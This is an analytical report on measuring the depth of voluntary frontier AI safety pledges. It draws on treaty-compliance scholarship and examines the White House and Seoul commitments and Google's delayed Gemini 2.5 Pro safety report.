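# Measuring the depth of voluntary frontier AI commitments

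## The pledges of 2023 and 2024 and the problem of judging them

Voluntary frontier AI commitments are public safety promises that developers of the most capable AI systems make without being legally required to. Governments brokered the two best-known sets. The Biden White House obtained the first in July 2023, and the British and South Korean governments announced the second, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both documents are at most a few pages long, and neither includes a penalty for companies that break their commitments.

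### Who signed, and when

Companies signed the White House commitments in three rounds. The Associated Press reported the first seven on July 21, 2023 (O'Brien and Miller, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, 2023). The White House announced eight more that September. Apple followed on July 26, 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

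The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the sixteen companies that agreed to the Seoul commitments on the summit's opening day. The government added four more to the list on February 7, 2025, a few days before the follow-up summit in Paris, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them.

| Pledge | Date | Companies that joined | Total |
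|---|---|---|---|
| White House | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 7 |
| White House | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 15 |
| White House | July 2024 | Apple | 16 |
| Seoul | May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai | 16 |
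| Seoul | February 2025 | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia | 20 |

Ten companies appear on both lists, including all seven of the original White House group. All the companies on the White House list are American except Cohere and Stability AI, and some, such as Palantir and Salesforce, do not mainly build frontier models. The Seoul list includes companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

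The White House signatories said they intended their promises to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody undid the commitments.

### What the documents cover

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, from July 2023, contains eight commitments under three headings. Under "Safety", companies promise to red-team their models and to work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. Under "Security", they promise to protect unreleased model weights and to reward outsiders who report flaws. Under "Trust", they promise to develop a way for users to recognize AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on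 what models can and cannot do, research societal risks, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Red-teaming is a systematic search, by people assigned to the job, for a system's weaknesses and ways to misuse it. AI red teams often look for inputs that induce undesirable behavior, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts. Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on releasing weights to the public, describes them as, in effect, what the model has learned, and notes that anyone who has them can reuse or modify the model. Copying the weights is therefore enough, for most purposes, to steal the product.

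The Seoul document is narrower in subject and more detailed on procedure. Its eight numbered paragraphs fall under three "outcomes": companies will identify and manage risks, hold themselves accountable, and be open with outsiders about how they do it. The copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, also has a preamble in which the signatories affirm eight "current best practices" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). These are the eight White House headings in nearly the same words, so a company that signed at Seoul also took on the outline of the older pledge.

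The new part concerns safety frameworks, which are companies' published documents on how they will assess severe risks and what they will do when those risks appear. The Seoul signatories each pledged to publish one by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Three of the sixteen (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had detailed frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

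Most frameworks contain thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or risk at which the company says it will act differently. One of Anthropic's, as excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's framework has two levels. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches "High", and while it is still developing a model that reaches "Critical", whether or not it plans to release it.

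Both pledges also define the models they cover by a standard that changes over time. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, but the drafters have defined that threshold differently. Where the July 2023 text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the industry's current best, among which it names GPT-4 and Claude 2. Taken literally, a company that always trailed the leader would never have had a model in scope. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), replaced the industry's best with the signatory's own most advanced model. The Seoul definition covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise defines frontier AI by capability,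 with no set amount of training computation, and treats the boundary as shifting with the technology.

### Two promises side by side

When the Seoul pledge came out, Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), said he expected it to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety. The obvious way to judge is to count how many promises each company has kept, but comparing just two promises shows the problem with counting.

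In the seventh White House commitment, on societal risk research, the companies "commit generally" to several things, including "advancing privacy, protecting children". The September 2023 version has the same wording. The fourth Seoul paragraph covers what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep its risks below the thresholds.

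Almost any large technology company could keep the White House promise without changing what it does. Such a company already has a privacy team, reports child abuse material and funds some charities. The wording requires no more than this, and it is hard to name conduct that would break the promise. The Seoul promise is much more demanding. A company that sells access to its newest model could have to withhold that model, or stop building it, while competitors carried on. Earlier pledges had left this decision unclear. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis of the White House text, criticizes the companies for not explicitly saying how red-teaming results would affect release decisions.

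A tally would give two hypothetical companies that signed both documents the same score, one promise kept out of two. The first has a decent privacy office, set up years ago, and releases a model whose risks exceed the company's own threshold. The second does nothing for privacy or children, but cancels its most valuable product because it cannot make it safe.

The Seoul promise does not necessarily constrain a company much. Each company writes its own thresholds and decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable; the companies undertake to go ahead "only if they assess" that it is. A company that sets its thresholds high enough may never have to change what it does. It can also rewrite its thresholds, since the signatories reserved the right to change their approach provided that they explain the changes in public. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's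 framework between September 2023 and 2026. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to such documents, includes an earlier text in which Anthropic promised that if a model reached a level of capability that required a stricter security standard, it would pause training until that standard was in place. Anthropic later moved to commitments that it considered more realistic for one company acting alone. According to the study, Anthropic also removed a promise to delete model weights, and its announcement disclosed the removal of such hard commitments in general but did not mention this one.

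The Seoul promise could stop a company's main product, while the White House promise on privacy and children could not stop any product. How likely the Seoul promise is to do so depends on documents outside the pledge. Scholars of international agreements define the depth of a commitment as how far it requires its signatories to depart from what they would have done without it.

### Scoring a text and scoring conduct

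Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to count kept promises. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the text, and gave each of the 16 signatories a point for every indicator they found it had met, based on public evidence from the company up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. Yes-or-no indicators leave less room for scorers' personal judgment and let readers check each point.

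But every point weighs the same. Public reporting breaks into seven indicators and the protection of model weights into three, so reporting counts for more than twice as much in the total, only because the drafters of that paragraph listed more items. Three results show what else a tally can hide:

- All 16 companies earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues put this down to market forces, and it is easy to see why, since a company that wants customers will describe what its product can do.
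- Fourteen companies earned full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images. In many cases they did so because they make no models that produce audio or images.
- Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnership with two child-protection organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues say openly that they credited constructive steps even where a company's other conduct pointed the other way, because the wording gave them no better standard.

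None of this is a mistake in their scoring, which was meant to measure whether companies did what they said. Scoring the text of a pledge means asking what a company would have to do to keep it. A company can fully honor an empty promise or break a demanding one, so a record of compliance does not show how strict a pledge is.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI rated twelve published safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's framework may not reflect what it does. Anthropic's 34% does not conflict with the 80% it got from Wang and colleagues, who measured conduct against a vague pledge rather than the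 content of a document against a demanding standard.

The wording also has practical consequences, because a company that makes only loose promises has little to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though what would count as a violation remains legally unclear.

The Seoul deadline shows how the two kinds of score can differ. According to METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by late 2025. Of the other eight, six had published none, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as failures to honor the commitment. That is a poor record of conduct, but it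 is not evidence against the promise itself. Outsiders could see the failure because the promise specified a document and a date. Nobody can produce a similar list of companies that failed to advance privacy. A tally of kept promises therefore tends to favor vaguer pledges, because they are harder to break.

The pledge can differ even from the texts that companies wrote to fulfill it. All the signatories made the promise not to develop or deploy, but in METR's December 2025 comparison, nine of the twelve published frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment, eight contained conditions for halting development, and Cohere's contained neither.

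### Five scales

A measure of depth has to start from what each provision requires. A provision is a single promise within a pledge that can be scored separately. Five scales measure different aspects of what it requires, each from 0 to 3, with higher scores meaning more of the quality measured.

- Precision is how clearly the provision sets out what the company must do, to what standard and by when.
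- Obligation is how firmly the company binds itself, after allowing for qualifiers, exceptions and any right to withdraw.
- Delegation is how much authority outsiders have to interpret, check or change the commitment.
- Verifiability is whether an outsider can find out if the company kept the promise, with or without any authority to judge it.
- Effective cost is the part of the cost of keeping the promise that exceeds what the company would have spent anyway.

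A coder, a person who scores a text by written rules, can judge the first three almost entirely from the wording. Judging verifiability requires some knowledge of what companies disclose and what outsiders can test. Effective cost is the hardest to judge because it requires an estimate of what the company would have done without the pledge, and companies seldom publish that. Wang and colleagues encountered the same lack of information, and they recommend that signatories report on each commitment six months after making it, partly to show whether they changed anything because of it.

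The scores for the White House and Seoul provisions in later sections are this report's own coding, not figures from a published study, and each appears next to the pledge wording it is based on.

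## Depth: how far an agreement changes behaviour

The idea that a party may keep a promise only because the promise requires little of it comes from a 1990s dispute about treaties. Lawyers and political scientists had noticed that governments mostly keep their international agreements, although hardly anyone punishes those that don't. One group, the managerial school, concluded that governments should worry less about sanctions and more about helping each other comply. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but argued that, because governments choose which treaties to sign, a good record is weak evidence of whether treaties need enforcement.

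### Haydn or Mahler

They argue that governments could write many different treaties, and that negotiators consider how hard each would be to keep and how much enforcement it would need. Negotiators rarely put much time and effort into an agreement that they expect the parties to keep breaking, so the treaties that exist are mostly ones that the parties find easy to keep. A high rate of compliance could therefore mean either that governments would keep any agreement, however demanding, or that they only make agreements that need little enforcement.

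Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music education have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts. She counts few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals do nothing for orchestras. But the orchestras that rehearse less have probably switched to easier pieces to avoid embarrassing themselves, playing Haydn where they might have played Mahler. She can learn little from her count unless she allows for the difficulty of the music.

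Downs and colleagues consider two definitions of an agreement's depth. The first is the share of the possible joint gains that the agreement captures. If perfect cooperation on fishing were worth $10 billion a year to a group of countries, and their treaty delivered $2 billion, its depth would be one fifth. The second is how far the agreement requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it. The first is arguably closer to what people care about in the end, but calculating it requires knowing what an ideal treaty would achieve. Downs and colleagues consider that too difficult, so they use the second.

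This still requires guessing what would have happened without the treaty. They suggest using conditions at the time of signing or extending the trend of the years before, and admit that both estimates are crude. The section on effective cost discusses how to estimate such a baseline for companies. The definition is also biased, because it makes cooperation look shallow wherever there was little to gain from it. It covers what a treaty requires rather than what happens afterwards, since the requirement is the standard for judging compliance.

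### Why deeper agreements need stronger punishment

The rest of their argument is a model of two countries that tax each other's imports. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but in any single period each does better by keeping its own tariff high, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Without a treaty, each country charges 100 percent, and a treaty cuts both tariffs by the same amount. If one country cheats, the other suspends the treaty for a fixed number of periods, *n*, and both go back to high tariffs. Cheating does not pay as long as

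gain from cheating once ≤ benefit of the treaty per period × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

The 0.95 is the discount factor, which means that a country values a benefit in the next period at 95 percent of the same benefit now. The sum in brackets is about 1.85 for a punishment of two periods and 19 for a punishment that never ends, which is the maximum for any threat to suspend the treaty.

As tariff cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. An appendix to the paper gives a simple formula for each country's welfare that is approximately correct for small cuts. Under this formula, doubling the cut quadruples the gain from cheating but at first only about doubles the benefit of the treaty. A 5 percent cut needs a punishment of two periods, and even a permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than 37.19 percent. These figures depend on the numbers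 Downs and colleagues put into the model, so they are not predictions about real tariffs. The general result is that deeper agreements need more severe punishments.

The punishment only has to make the cheater lose at least as much as it gained. It does not have to be fair or match the harm done. Governments can also punish without a court, by retaliating on their own or by withholding cooperation on some other matter.

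None of this applies where nobody gains by breaking the rules. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) gives the examples of rules for bank transfers between countries and for handling emergencies at sea. A country might have preferred a different rule, but once the others have adopted one, it does best to follow it. Some promises AI companies could make are similar, such as using a common format for reporting security flaws. A promise to withhold a dangerous model while competitors sell theirs is much closer to the tariff case. Since neither the White House nor the Seoul pledge includes a penalty, the model suggests that companies will either have promised little or break some of what they promised. Bad publicity could partly substitute for a penalty, and Downs counts the loss of a good reputation as a form of enforcement.

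### The evidence from treaties

Downs and colleagues suspected that deep agreements without enforcement are rare, and checked this against the arms agreements the United States had made since 1945. SALT I, the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building no new ones, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. SALT II would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Both countries could have kept to these terms while building roughly what they had planned.

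The later START treaty cut warheads by about 40 percent, which looks much deeper. But the Soviet Union collapsed, so its earlier plans are a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. Between the world wars, the Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships. Downs and colleagues describe it as the boldest arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most violations. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret.

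In trade, enforcement grew stronger as the rules became stricter. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. The World Trade Organization, which replaced GATT, lets rulings and retaliation go ahead unless every member objects.

Downs and colleagues picked these few cases themselves. Downs later reported a broader test on the fifty multilateral environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only nonbinding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement under domestic law. Downs and two co-authors scored each agreement for depth and for strength of enforcement, and the correlation between the scores was 0.74.

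That is a strong correlation, but it is open to more than one reading, because the depth scores measured how much behavior had changed since signing, not what the agreements required. If sanctions make governments obey, agreements with sanctions will show more change even when they require no more than others. The scores also include changes that had other causes, such as a cheap substitute for a banned chemical. Downs himself calls the measure "admittedly crude". The correlation fits both the claim that governments attach sanctions to demanding agreements and the simpler claim that sanctions work, and the managerial school would have had trouble with either.

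### Ambiguity and incapacity

*On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) is the best-known statement of the managerial position. Chayes and Chayes argue that no empirical procedure can establish how well governments comply with their agreements in general. They treat both "governments usually keep their word" and "governments break their word when it suits them" as working assumptions, and find the first more useful. The managerial school mostly attributes violations to ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity to carry out the treaty, and social or economic changes that nobody controls, rather than to a calculation that a violation would benefit the government. Its remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. If this is right, the tariff model describes a temptation that seldom explains real violations.

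There is good evidence that governments' capacity affects compliance. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998), a research review, cites a comparison of nine countries under five environmental accords that found administrative capacity to be crucial. Some governments lacked the trained staff, money, legal authority or information to do what they had promised.

Downs replies that ambiguity and incapacity are often deliberate. Negotiators may choose vague wording because they could not agree on anything clearer, and a government can later use it to excuse a violation. Governments also partly choose how much to spend on carrying out a treaty. If ambiguity were accidental, governments would be eager to clear it up once it caused a problem, but Downs expects that they usually would not be. He adds that rare punishment proves little, because punishment is not needed when the threat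 of it works.

Both camps cite the rules on oil discharges from tankers as evidence. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 regulators began requiring tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. The managerial school credits transparency, because an inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day, far more than a typical fine. The two explanations are compatible, since a port can detain a ship for missing equipment only if someone can tell that it is missing, and both are probably right.

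The managerial account fits company pledges less well than treaties. Vague treaty language can lead a government to break a rule by accident, but the White House promise on privacy and children is so vague that it is hard to break at all. Google and Microsoft also cannot convincingly blame a shortage of trained staff or money, although the techniques needed to keep some promises may not exist yet.

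### Whether compliance is worth studying

Some scholars go further than Downs and colleagues and question whether compliance is worth studying at all. According to a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Lisa Martin's *Against Compliance* concludes that compliance is the wrong measure of whether international law changes what states do. Howse and Teitel object in *Beyond Compliance* that judging international law by whether states follow its rules oversimplifies the many purposes it serves.

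Compliance can be a misleading measure of how far an agreement changes behaviour. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the International Whaling Convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases set Russia's target relative to its 1990 emissions. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* points out that the collapse of the Soviet economy had already greatly reduced Russia's emissions since then, so it had little left to do. Conversely, a country that halves its pollution under a treaty requiring a 60 percent cut has broken the treaty, though it may have changed more than any country that kept an easier one.

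There are practical reasons to keep measuring compliance. *Varieties of Effectiveness* argues that if governments often break international law, people will want to know what would make them comply more. Chayes and Chayes add that drafters usually design treaties to reduce the problem they address, so compliance can be a reasonable first approximation of success. Compliance and depth are most useful together, because a demanding promise achieves nothing if everyone breaks it.

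### Deep agreements that are not law, and shallow ones that are

According to Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), a declaration that is explicitly not binding could have exactly the same content as a treaty. Their paper, *The Concept of Legalization*, defines legalization, the degree to which a commitment has the features of law, by obligation, precision and delegation. The definition leaves out the content of the rules and their "degree of stringency". It also leaves out whether anyone obeys the rules, because otherwise nobody could ask whether legalization improves compliance. Later sections adapt obligation, precision and delegation to company pledges.

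Real agreements can be found for all four combinations:

| | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Legalized | World Trade Organization agreements | SALT I interim agreement |
| Not legalized | Helsinki Final Act | Early agreements of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) |

Abbott and colleagues rate the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property high on obligation, precision and delegation. Downs and colleagues treat the organization's rules as a clear case of deepening cooperation. American and Soviet arms treaties were binding and precise but gave outsiders little authority, and SALT I changed little. Downs describes the early agreements of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, as often little more than statements of principles, which gave members little reason to break them.

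The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was an agreement between Western countries and the Soviet bloc. Abbott and colleagues describe it as moderately precise, explicitly nonbinding and weak in delegation. They do not rate its depth, so calling it deep is this report's own judgment. Its signatories promised to respect freedom of thought, conscience and religion, which would have required a very large change from governments that jailed dissidents.

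Depth and legalization are separate qualities, so a pledge needs a separate score for each. Suppose a company signs a contract to publish a safety report on the first of every month, and the contract lets an outside auditor check the reports and fine the company for missing one. The contract would score well on obligation, precision and delegation, the three elements of legalization. But if the company already published such a report every month, the contract would score low on depth because it would barely change what the company does.

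In practice, more legalized agreements may still be deeper, as the link between sanctions and change in environmental agreements suggests. But within a single area, legalization can increase without adding much depth. In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which was binding but mostly vague. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise rules on the chemicals that destroy ozone. That was a large step in legalization, but the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, whom Downs and colleagues quote, concluded that the protocol "codified reductions in CFC emissions that polluters were voluntarily prepared to accomplish". Most of the reductions came before countries ratified it.

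A defender of the protocol could answer that producers cut back because they expected the rules. A baseline taken just before ratification would then hide part of the protocol's effect. The same problem arises with the three companies that already had safety frameworks when they promised at Seoul to publish one.

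## Precision: whether a pledge says what must be done

The Montreal Protocol mainly added precision to the Vienna Convention. Abbott and colleagues call a rule precise if it makes clear what someone must do in a given situation, including both the aim and the means. Precision, they write, "narrows the scope for reasonable interpretation". Two people who read a precise promise in good faith will usually agree on whether a company has kept it, but they may reasonably disagree about a vague one.

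### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. Abbott and colleagues illustrate the difference with driving, where "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a rule and "Do not drive recklessly" is a standard. Lawmakers who write a rule decide in advance which conduct is unacceptable, whereas a standard leaves that decision until afterwards, usually to a court that looks at the facts of the case. Drivers know exactly what the speed limit forbids, but it doesn't prohibit driving 45 on an icy road. The ban on reckless driving covers that case but leaves other drivers unsure what it allows.

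Drafters often combine precise and vague terms. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community banned price-fixing agreements between firms, which its drafters could identify in advance. Because they could not foresee every harmful agreement, they also banned any whose "object or effect" was to distort competition. The second ban was vague, but European courts and officials had the authority to apply it, and their decisions and regulations gradually built up a detailed body of law.

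Vague wording gives power to whoever interprets it. When governments negotiated the charter of the International Criminal Court in 1998, the United States wanted to limit the court's authority, so it pressed for clear and specific definitions of each crime. Where no court exists, Abbott and colleagues observe, the interpreters are usually the parties whose conduct the rule is supposed to govern. Company pledges are in this position. Judges may clarify a vague statute as they apply it, but a pledge stays vague unless the companies choose to clarify it.

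A promise can be both voluntary and precise. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is not binding, yet Abbott and colleagues call it remarkably precise. Its supporters presumably wanted detail because they thought it would give the declaration more weight.

### The scale

Abbott and colleagues list five levels of precision. The highest covers rules that leave only narrow questions of interpretation, and the lowest covers wording so general that nobody can determine whether conduct complies. They warn that the precision of different wordings is hard to compare "except in a gross sense". John King Gamble, whose work they cite, scored treaties on a four-point scale of "concreteness" but did not explain what the points meant.

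This report also uses a four-point scale. The promises in the right-hand column are invented, and all concern the same subject.

| Score | What the wording fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only a goal | "We will be open about the safety of our models." |
| 1 | A kind of action, without a standard | "We will share information about how we test our models." |
| 2 | An action that a reader can judge done or not done, with the standard or the date left open | "We will publish a safety report on every major model." |
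| 3 | The action, the standard, and a date or trigger | "Within 30 days of the public first being able to use a model, we will publish the results of every safety test we ran on it." |

In this table, "standard" means a measure of how much or how well the company must do something, not a loosely worded legal norm like the ban on reckless driving.

Treaties offer examples of the lower scores. A side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement requires governments to "provide for high labor standards", which names a goal and would score 0. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires its members to pursue negotiations on disarmament "in good faith". This would score 1, because negotiating is an action but the treaty does not specify how much is enough. According to the US State Department's manual, parties to a very general undertaking with no criteria for performance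 often did not intend to be legally bound.

A pledge's deadline matters as much as its standard, because a company that promises a report without giving a date can delay it indefinitely without breaking the pledge.

### Why a precise promise can be an easy one

Abbott and colleagues also give an example, which they credit to the legal philosopher Fred Schauer, of a vaguer rule doing more than a precise one. Suppose drivers on a road normally go 50 miles per hour. A speed limit of 55 changes nothing, but a sign that reads "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40, if they take "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below their normal speed. On the scale above, the limit scores 3 and the sign scores 1.

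The example depends on how fast people would drive without the rule and how they understand "slowly", neither of which a reader could learn from the wording. The first is the baseline, which the scale for effective cost covers. As for the second, the drivers in the example are conscientious, but a driver in a hurry could decide that 50 is slow enough. Abbott and colleagues still expect that a vague rule will usually have less effect than a precise one, because vagueness lets people interpret the rule in their own favor.

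Drafters can also use precision to weaken a promise, by spelling out exceptions and loopholes. A promise to publish at least one page about each model within a year of its release would score 3 but require almost nothing of the company. Even the promise that scores 3 in the table would let a company publish less by running fewer tests. A high precision score means that people can tell what would count as breaking the promise, not that the promise is strict.

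### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the spring of 2025, Google and its critics disagreed about whether it had broken a promise. The dispute was over two points that the pledges had not specified. On March 25, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, the document in which developers usually describe how they built and tested a model.

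Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the promises that critics believed Google had broken. Under the White House commitments, Google had agreed to publish reports on major new models, covering its safety evaluations, the models' significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. It had also signed up to the G7's October 2023 voluntary code of conduct, which includes a promise to report publicly on what systems can and cannot do. At Seoul it made a similar promise and agreed to explain whether and how outsiders take part in assessing its models.

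A Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that there was no report yet because the release was "experimental". She said Google wanted to collect feedback from a limited release first and would publish the model card with the production version. But according to TIME, Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

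The model card came out on April 16, 22 days after the release, when Google was calling the model a "preview". It was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager", and a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". On April 28 Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that gave details of specific evaluations, which had found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. A longer report appeared in late June.

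On August 29 the activist group PauseAI published an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The press counted 60 British parliamentarians among the signatories, and the online version now lists 63. The letter accused the company of failing to honor the Seoul commitments, and argued that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed, whatever the company calls it. Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

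The two sides agreed on nearly all the dates. They disagreed about what counts as a release and, if there had been one, when the report was due. The White House wording, as the American nonprofit SSTI reproduces it, is that companies "will publish reports for all new significant model public releases". The Seoul wording is that they will "publicly report model or system capabilities". Neither includes a deadline, so both fit the description of a 2 on the scale. Different readings give Google quite different records:

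| When the release happened | When the report was due | The model card of April 16 |
|---|---|---|
| March 25, when the public could first use the model | The same day | 22 days late |
| March 25 | Within a month | On time, though the detailed version was three days late |
| April 16, when the model was a "preview" | The same day | On time |
| When Google declared the model final | The same day | Early |
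| Any of these | No date | On time |

The critics have the better argument about the release, since both pledges concern what the public can use and few people would call a product with that many potential users an experiment. Their point about the deadline is also fair, because a report is most useful when people are starting to use the model, but it rests on an inference about the promise's purpose. Google could accept March 25 as the release date and still correctly say that it had never promised a report on any particular day.

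The first paragraph of the Seoul text does set a deadline for assessing risks, which companies do "before deploying" a model, but that deadline does not mention publication. Google said that it had done its testing in time. Bankston suggested that the delay arose either because Google had not finished its tests or because it had a new policy of holding back results until a model reached all its users. Nobody outside the company could tell which explanation was right.

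The critics' strongest complaint was about the eighth paragraph, on explaining the role of outsiders. In a separate background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the first paragraph but of explicitly violating the eighth, because Google would not tell reporters whether governments had tested the model. The April 28 card mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google did not tell TIME until August that it had given the model to three outside firms and to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had received it only after the release. Five months is a long time to leave a simple question unanswered, but the eighth paragraph has no deadline. It also does not require an explanation for each model, so a company could argue that one general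 description of its practice is enough.

Google's pledges were also inconsistent with each other. Abbott and colleagues argue that a set of rules is precise only if each rule is clear and the rules fit together. The White House text refers to "public releases" and the Seoul text to "deploying", while the G7 promise that Nolan and Kahn quote does not say what event triggers it.

Other companies have relied on other undefined words. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would not publish a safety report on GPT-4.1. It explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which it had evaluated for safety. The Seoul definition of a frontier model does not specify which benchmarks count or how close to the best a model must come.

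The parliamentarians mostly asked for better drafting. They wanted Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish a timeline for its safety reports, and to name the outside testers of each model and the dates of their tests. If Google did all this, its reporting promise would come much closer to a 3. The case also gives coders a rule for judging such wording consistently. A trigger such as "release" counts as fixed only if the pledge defines it, or if companies could not plausibly choose between several meanings.

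### Reasons to leave things open

In both pledges, the companies justify loose wording on the grounds that the science is unsettled. The White House text describes model evaluation, including red-teaming, as "an open area of scientific inquiry". The Seoul signatories cite "the evolving state of the science" as their reason for reserving the right to change their approaches. This argument is serious, because companies that had promised in 2023 to run a particular list of tests might still be running them after researchers had found them useless, and publishing good results that were meaningless.

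But the argument applies to the standard and hardly at all to the date. Scientists may not know the best way to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but a company can still name the day it will publish the results it has. A pledge can also score 3 without naming any test, as the invented promise does.

Loose wording can also leave room to improve. A company that takes a general promise seriously may keep raising its own standard, whereas it could stop once it had met a precise requirement. A company that must publish on the day of release may rush its tests or write a thin report. This is a reason to choose a later deadline, such as a month after release, which is just as precise and much easier to meet.

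The remaining argument is that more companies will sign a vague text. Abbott and colleagues mention the view that agreements with fewer features of law may be the best way to accommodate parties with different interests, and the Seoul signatories came from several continents. After the Seoul summit, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, given reports that three of four major developers had not yet provided the pre-release testing access they had agreed to in 2023. In its reply, published in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the ministry called the new commitments "a historic first".

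Wide membership has value, but a deadline does not necessarily drive companies away. All signatories of the Seoul document accepted a deadline for publishing a safety framework. They may have accepted it because there was no penalty for missing it, and nobody knows how many would have refused a deadline for reports on each new model, which would have affected their product launches.

Despite these benefits, vagueness leaves each company to interpret its own promise. Google decided what "release" meant and OpenAI decided what "frontier" meant, and each answer affected the company's own obligations. Either company could reach a convenient reading without being dishonest. The parliamentarians could publish a different reading, but nobody had the authority to choose between them. Hassabis has since called for an outside body with the power to screen the most advanced models, according to Axios'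 *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

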